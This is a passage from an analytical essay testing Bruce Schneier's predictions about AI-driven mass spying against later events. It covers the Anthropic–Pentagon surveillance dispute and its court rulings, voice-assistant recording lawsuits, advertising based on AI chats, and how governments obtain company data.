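Amodei (2026) writes in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, was the first leading AI company to put its models on the US government's classified networks. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited using the models for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans".

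In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts, and in February he gave Anthropic three days to accept the term. Anthropic refused, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop working with the company. In March Hegseth declared Claude a "supply chain risk", which led to an order to remove it from the Pentagon's systems.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that the military makes military decisions and supported lawful foreign intelligence work, but he called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values" (quoted in Common Dreams). The Pentagon replied that it could not depend on a supplier that could change the software's restrictions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises a memorandum by the official Emil Michael, who wrote that an Anthropic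 executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Michael took this as a reason to doubt that the software would keep working. Anthropic said the episode reflected a misunderstanding and that the company had no "kill switch".

Anthropic's extra clause matters because some mass surveillance of Americans may be lawful, a point both sides leave out. If the law already prohibited all of it, a contract for "any lawful use" would exclude it too, and the clause would add little. Just Security points out that the government does not count surveillance under Section 702 or Executive Order 12333 as "mass domestic surveillance", since neither targets Americans. On that reading, Anthropic's terms would also have allowed much of what Schneier calls mass spying.

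Courts have ruled differently on two versions of the designation. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, threw out one as unlawful retaliation. Popular AI (2026) explained in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* that the Pentagon may stop buying Claude but may not punish Anthropic for refusing its terms. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a different law. The majority held that the statute "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

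On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive.

The dispute shows that Pentagon officials were prepared to lose a model they already used for intelligence analysis rather than let a supplier rule out spying on Americans, though it does not prove that they planned such spying. Even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon could still buy from a company more willing to allow it.

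### Limits that have worked

Schneier was wrong to say at the end of the Slate essay that "we haven't done anything to limit mass surveillance", as an article he wrote with Cindy Cohn, a lawyer who long led the Electronic Frontier Foundation, shows. *25 Years of Mass Surveillance Is Enough* (Schneier and Cohn, 2026) recounts how the US government began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk after the attacks of September 2001. From 2006, the government relied on a secret interpretation of Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which had previously allowed only more targeted access.

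In May 2015 a federal appeals court rejected that reading, ruling that records of every American's calls were not "relevant to an authorized investigation", The Intercept reported. In June Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which gave the NSA 180 days to shut the programme down. The American Civil Liberties Union asked the court to end it sooner, but the judges deferred to Congress and kept the 29 November deadline.

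Schneier and Cohn say that the Act ended indiscriminate collection but still lets the government obtain a tremendous number of phone records. So Schneier's claim to The Register that Congress merely "tweaked the law around the edges" is easier to defend than the line in Slate, but it still slightly understates what Congress did. The NSA also stopped "abouts" collection, a part of Section 702 surveillance that gathered messages that merely mentioned a target. Just Security attributes this partly to the number of Americans it affected.

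The history is only slightly reassuring. The phone-records programme ran for about fourteen years, and the government officially confirmed it only after Snowden leaked documents about it. The court interpreted a statute and did not rule that bulk collection was unconstitutional, so a future Congress could authorise something similar. Schneier and Cohn add that the national-security agencies have never published a full cost-benefit analysis of such programmes. If the agencies kept collecting for years without showing that it worked, a high rate of false alarms may not stop them from using AI to listen.

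### Remedies and outlook

In the Guardian essay, Schneier and Penney propose bans on facial recognition, limits on tracking people and keeping their data, rules against the most invasive uses of AI, and reforms to break up powerful alliances between states and technology companies. Schneier also wants a comprehensive federal privacy law, and still supports his 2015 proposal to break up the NSA so that separate agencies protect and intercept communications. He told The Register that he did not expect either soon.

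Just Security has a narrower proposal that deals more directly with mass spying. Congress would require agencies to disclose how their language models perform and how they affect Americans, and to show that the rules on retention, masking and querying still work when analysts use the models. Agencies could meet this requirement without giving up AI, so it would probably be easier to pass than a breakup of the NSA.

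Schneier is pessimistic about the near future because governments and companies are "punch-drunk on our data" and have no real incentive to change. He is optimistic over a fifty-year span, and told The Register that he expects people to look back on today's mass surveillance the way they now see sweatshops, as evidence of a less ethical past.

That optimism is hard to reconcile with the essay he wrote with Penney a year later. If constant surveillance stops people from questioning accepted norms, it should also make it harder for them to oppose surveillance. Schneier can be right about both only if surveillance stays incomplete enough, for long enough, for opposition to form.

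## Whether companies will listen to their users

"Corporations will spy on people," Schneier wrote in the Slate essay. He expected advertising to drive this spying, as it already drives surveillance. What people say reveals their moods and secrets, which he called "catnip for marketers". He thought Google might not be the first to use its users' conversations, but that its advertisers would demand it once others did.

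Suppose two companies sell advertising space and only one of them reads its users' messages. A man writes to a friend that his washing machine has died. The company that reads messages can sell a washing-machine maker an ad aimed at him that afternoon, while its rival can only offer ads aimed at people who fit a general profile. The maker moves its spending to the first company, and the rival has to start reading messages too or accept lower prices, even if nobody at either company is curious about the man.

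A law that bound both companies would remove this pressure. Customers might also object so strongly that reading their messages would lose money. Or the companies might learn little more from the messages, since a man with a broken washing machine will probably search for a new one anyway. Schneier doesn't expect objections to last. He told Malwarebytes that when Facebook did something new there was an outcry, and "after a couple months, it was the new normal".

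### Why Google stopped scanning Gmail

Schneier's example is Google, which used to choose ads by scanning the contents of Gmail messages. He wrote that it stopped "almost certainly because the keyword data it collected was so poor". If he is right, better AI would remove the reason Google stopped.

Google gave a different reason. Diane Greene, who ran its cloud business, announced the change on 23 June 2017 in *As G Suite gains traction in the enterprise* (Greene, 2017). She explained that Google did not use email for ads in G Suite, its office software for businesses, and would bring free Gmail into line later that year. A Bloomberg report carried by TechCentral said the decision came from the cloud unit, not the advertising team. Some business customers had not understood that Google scanned only the free accounts. The report also said that scanned email had given marketers "a much more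 targeted way to reach consumers", the opposite of what Schneier inferred.

Neither account gives figures for what the ads earned. But Google kept showing ads in Gmail and targeted them using data from search and YouTube. The most likely explanation is that email data was useful for targeting but replaceable, and worth less to Google than the corporate customers that scanning put off. If so, better AI would make scanning more tempting without removing the reason Google stopped.

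Google was also facing a lawsuit from people who did not use Gmail but whose messages to Gmail users it had scanned. In March 2017 the judge, Lucy Koh, questioned a proposed settlement under which Google would scan messages for advertising only after they reached the inbox, Fortune (2017) reported. The parties reached a new deal in July, according to Law360's *Matera v. Google LLC*. Koh gave it final approval in February 2018, and MLex's *Judge grants final approval to second settlement in Gmail privacy case* (2018) says the settlement barred Google from processing emails for advertising before delivery. Google's own announcement also covered scanning after delivery.

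### What voice assistants save

Schneier also wrote that Siri, Alexa and Google's assistant "are already always listening; the conversations just aren't being saved yet".

The first half is true in a limited sense. The microphone on a smart speaker stays on, and the device continually checks the sound for a wake word such as "Alexa". When it detects one, it starts sending audio to the company's servers, including a fraction of a second from before the word. It sometimes wakes by mistake. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a lawsuit against Amazon, cites evidence that an Alexa device makes about 2.4 million checks a month, nearly one a second, and gets roughly one in a million wrong. That is only two or three false wakes a month for each device, but hundreds of millions across all devices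 since Amazon introduced Alexa.

The second half was wrong about anything said after a wake word. Amazon saved it as both an audio file and a transcript, according to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC's case against the company ended in a $25 million settlement in 2023, before Schneier's essay appeared. The FTC alleged that Amazon kept children's recordings indefinitely. When users asked Amazon to delete recordings, it removed files from some places but kept transcripts elsewhere. For at least a year, 30,000 employees had access to users' recordings, and many of them didn't need it for their work.

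Amazon also kept recordings from false wakes, so it saved some conversations between people at home. But false wakes made up only about 1 per cent of recordings, and many caught just a few words. Schneier was right that nobody was saving most household talk.

Apple and Google had the same problem. In 2019 it emerged that contractors were listening to accidental Siri recordings. MacRumors (2025) reported that Apple stopped using the contractors and later moved some of Siri's processing onto the device. In September 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave final approval to Apple's $95 million settlement over unintended activations in *Lopez v. Apple, Inc* (2025). Google's $68 million settlement received final approval on 13 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval*, put the number of claimants at 1.49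 million and noted that Google denies wrongdoing.

Users in the Google case said accidental recordings led to targeted ads, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026). The settlement does not establish that this happened. Apple says it has never used Siri data to build marketing profiles. Scientific American's *Is Your Tech Listening?* cites a 2021 poll in which two-thirds of British adults had noticed an ad that seemed to follow from a recent conversation. Psychologists attribute much of this to confirmation bias, because people forget the thousands of ads that match nothing they said.

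The evidence about commands is better. In *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem*, Iqbal, Nikkhah Bahrami and colleagues (2022) set up nine Amazon Echo speakers with separate accounts and gave each an interest, such as fashion, religion or wine. They installed 50 popular Alexa apps on each speaker and played it the apps' sample commands. Then they visited websites while logged in to each account and compared the ads with those for a tenth account that had used no apps. Advertisers bid up to 30 times more to reach some of the nine accounts than to reach the tenth.

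This supports Schneier's premise that advertisers will pay for data from smart speakers. But the valuable data was which apps someone used, and the researchers noted that Amazon did not use the voice recordings directly to target ads. Tracking app use is closer to surveillance than to spying, by Schneier's definitions.

Generative AI has since given Amazon a reason to send more audio to its servers. On 28 March 2025, Amazon withdrew an option that let some Echo owners process commands on the device, because its new AI features needed the cloud. SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out* reported that the option worked on only three models and that under 0.03 per cent of customers used it. Users can still tell Amazon not to save their recordings, but then lose personalisation features, according to The Conversation (2025). The change did not make Alexa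 record talk between wake words.

### Advertising based on AI chats

The clearest support for Schneier's forecast came two years after his essay. Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's spoken and typed conversations with its AI to choose the posts and ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. Someone who chats about hiking might get ads for hiking boots. More than a billion people were using Meta AI every month. Roytburg (2025) reported that the change also covers conversations through Meta's smart glasses.

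Meta said it would not show people ads based on chats about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade-union membership. The list omits much of what Schneier meant by moods and secrets, such as debt, loneliness or a failing marriage. The promise also doesn't limit what Meta stores.

OpenAI said in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT in the United States, matching them to the user's current conversation without showing the conversation to advertisers. Euronews' *ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week* (2026) reported that the ads were due to reach Europe in late August. The order of events fits Schneier's prediction that other companies would follow the first, but it doesn't show that competition with Meta was the cause. OpenAI may also have needed the revenue, since it had hundreds of millions of users who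 paid nothing and cost money to serve.

These companies are reading what people tell a chatbot, which is different from listening to people talk to each other. In Schneier's detective example, the target would be confiding in the detective, who would no longer need a bug. The difference may not comfort someone who did not realise that an advertising company ran the chatbot, but reading these chats still leaves most human conversation out of reach.

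The distinction weakens when people talk to a chatbot about someone else. Naidu (2025) pointed out in *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* that Instagram's revised privacy policy covers information that other people give Meta's AI about a user. If a woman asks Meta AI how to help her brother through his divorce, Meta may learn about the divorce from a conversation he took no part in.

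### Messages at work and wearable recorders

Employers come closer to mass spying in Schneier's sense. In February 2024 CNBC reported that Walmart, Delta and Starbucks were among the clients of Aware, whose AI analyses employees' messages to each other on services such as Slack and Microsoft Teams. Aware said it held data on about 20 billion interactions involving more than three million employees. The software was analysing conversations without first identifying a suspect, and it must have been doing so before Schneier wrote that the era of mass spying was about to begin.

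Employers pay for the analysis because they want to know about morale, harassment and leaks, and they can get the messages easily because they control the accounts. Advertising played no part, so Schneier's prediction that companies would spy holds up better here than his explanation of why. The spying is also limited to work, at least for staff who keep their private conversations off their employer's systems.

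Wearable recorders could capture conversations that other devices miss. In July 2025 Amazon agreed to buy Bee, which makes a wristband that listens throughout the day and turns conversations into summaries and reminders. Bee said it did not keep the audio, but that protects people less than it seems to, because Schneier expects spies to want searchable summaries. The wearer has chosen the device, but the friends and colleagues around them may not know it is there.

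### What the law has stopped

In the law-journal version of the essay, Schneier called for strong data-privacy rules and cited the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in a footnote. The regulation requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data and lets people object to some uses. Meta excluded the EU, the UK and South Korea when it began using AI chats for ads, so privacy law probably delayed the practice there.

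It has not kept AI companies away from Europeans' data. In October 2026 Meta introduced new terms on using people's data for AI. People in the EU and UK can object to certain uses "for now", according to *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* (Cole, 2026). That right covers AI training but not advertising, and it protects only people who object.

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, so people there have turned to older laws against wiretapping. US federal law generally lets someone who is part of a conversation record it. In the Alexa case, Judge Robert Lasnik treated Amazon as a party to any command addressed to the device. In his order of 31 March 2026, he wrote that an accidental recording is different because the people in the room were talking only to each other. He allowed three people's wiretap claims over such recordings to continue.

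One of them, Lorlie Tesoriero, lived with an Alexa device that her husband had set up. Lasnik allowed her claim under Washington state law only for recordings made before she sued in 2021. He reasoned that by suing, she showed she knew about false wakes, and that by continuing to live with the device, she implicitly consented to them. This reasoning helps companies whose eavesdropping becomes well known, because fewer people can then say they did not agree to it.

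AI call analysis is a harder case because the software's maker may not be a party to the call. People who had phoned companies including Verizon sued Google in California over a product that transcribes and analyses customer-service calls as they happen. In February 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, reasoning that Google could count as an eavesdropper if it was able to use the calls for its own purposes, even if it never did. The ruling threatens a common way of selling AI, but it did not order Google to stop.

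American cases have forced companies to change some practices. The Gmail settlement barred Google from scanning emails for advertising before delivering them. Amazon may no longer use voice recordings to improve its products once customers have asked it to delete them. Apple agreed to delete individual Siri recordings from before October 2019, according to *$95M Apple Siri Settlement, Approved by Court, Resolves Class Action Lawsuit*. But no case has made a company give up wake words or stop basing ads on AI chats. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) asked the FTC to suspend Meta's use of AI chats for ads, arguing that most users do not read corporate blogs and that Meta's email to users was too brief.

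The payments are also small. People whose conversations Google Assistant recorded by mistake can expect about $2 to $10 each. A larger threat may come from Illinois, where a federal judge has allowed a suit on behalf of about 1.2 million Alexa users over Amazon's alleged collection of voiceprints (Varona, 2025, *Amazon Alexa Users Win Cert. Of 1.2M-Member BIPA Class*).

### How company data reaches governments

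A government can often get what a company has saved by compelling it to hand over records, though sometimes it needs a warrant from a judge. The US Supreme Court held in 2018 that the government needs a warrant for a week of someone's phone-location history, and in June 2026 it extended the requirement to shorter periods.

Agencies can also buy data. They maintain that the warrant rule applies only when they compel a company to produce records, not when they pay a data broker for similar information. FBI Director Kash Patel confirmed to Congress in 2026 that the bureau buys information on Americans from brokers and intends to continue, according to Schneier and Cohn. They warn that the more data companies collect for advertising, the more the police can get.

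Brokers mostly sell surveillance data in Schneier's sense. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* reports that US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. But several branches of the military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day and sometimes includes the contents of communications. The Pentagon does not count such purchases as mass domestic surveillance.

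Older software linked records through a shared name or phone number, but a language model can link them without either. Just Security describes studies in which models matched pseudonymous accounts to people's LinkedIn profiles and inferred political views from text that did not state them. An analyst could ask a model who in a collection of purchased data is likely to join a protest against the immigration agency ICE. The answer could easily be wrong. In one study, five models overestimated the chance that their answers were correct by 20 to 60 per cent. Analysts may still act on a false lead because they expect more blame for ignoring a real one.

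AI chats are less likely to reach governments through brokers. A company that sells targeted ads has good reason to keep the chats to itself, since an advertiser with its own copy would have less need to pay for the targeting. The government would more likely get them by compelling the company to hand them over. In 2024 the House passed a bill to stop federal agencies from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, but the Senate did not take it up. The bill was aimed at purchases, so even if it had become law, a company that stored its users' chats would still have to produce them under a court order.
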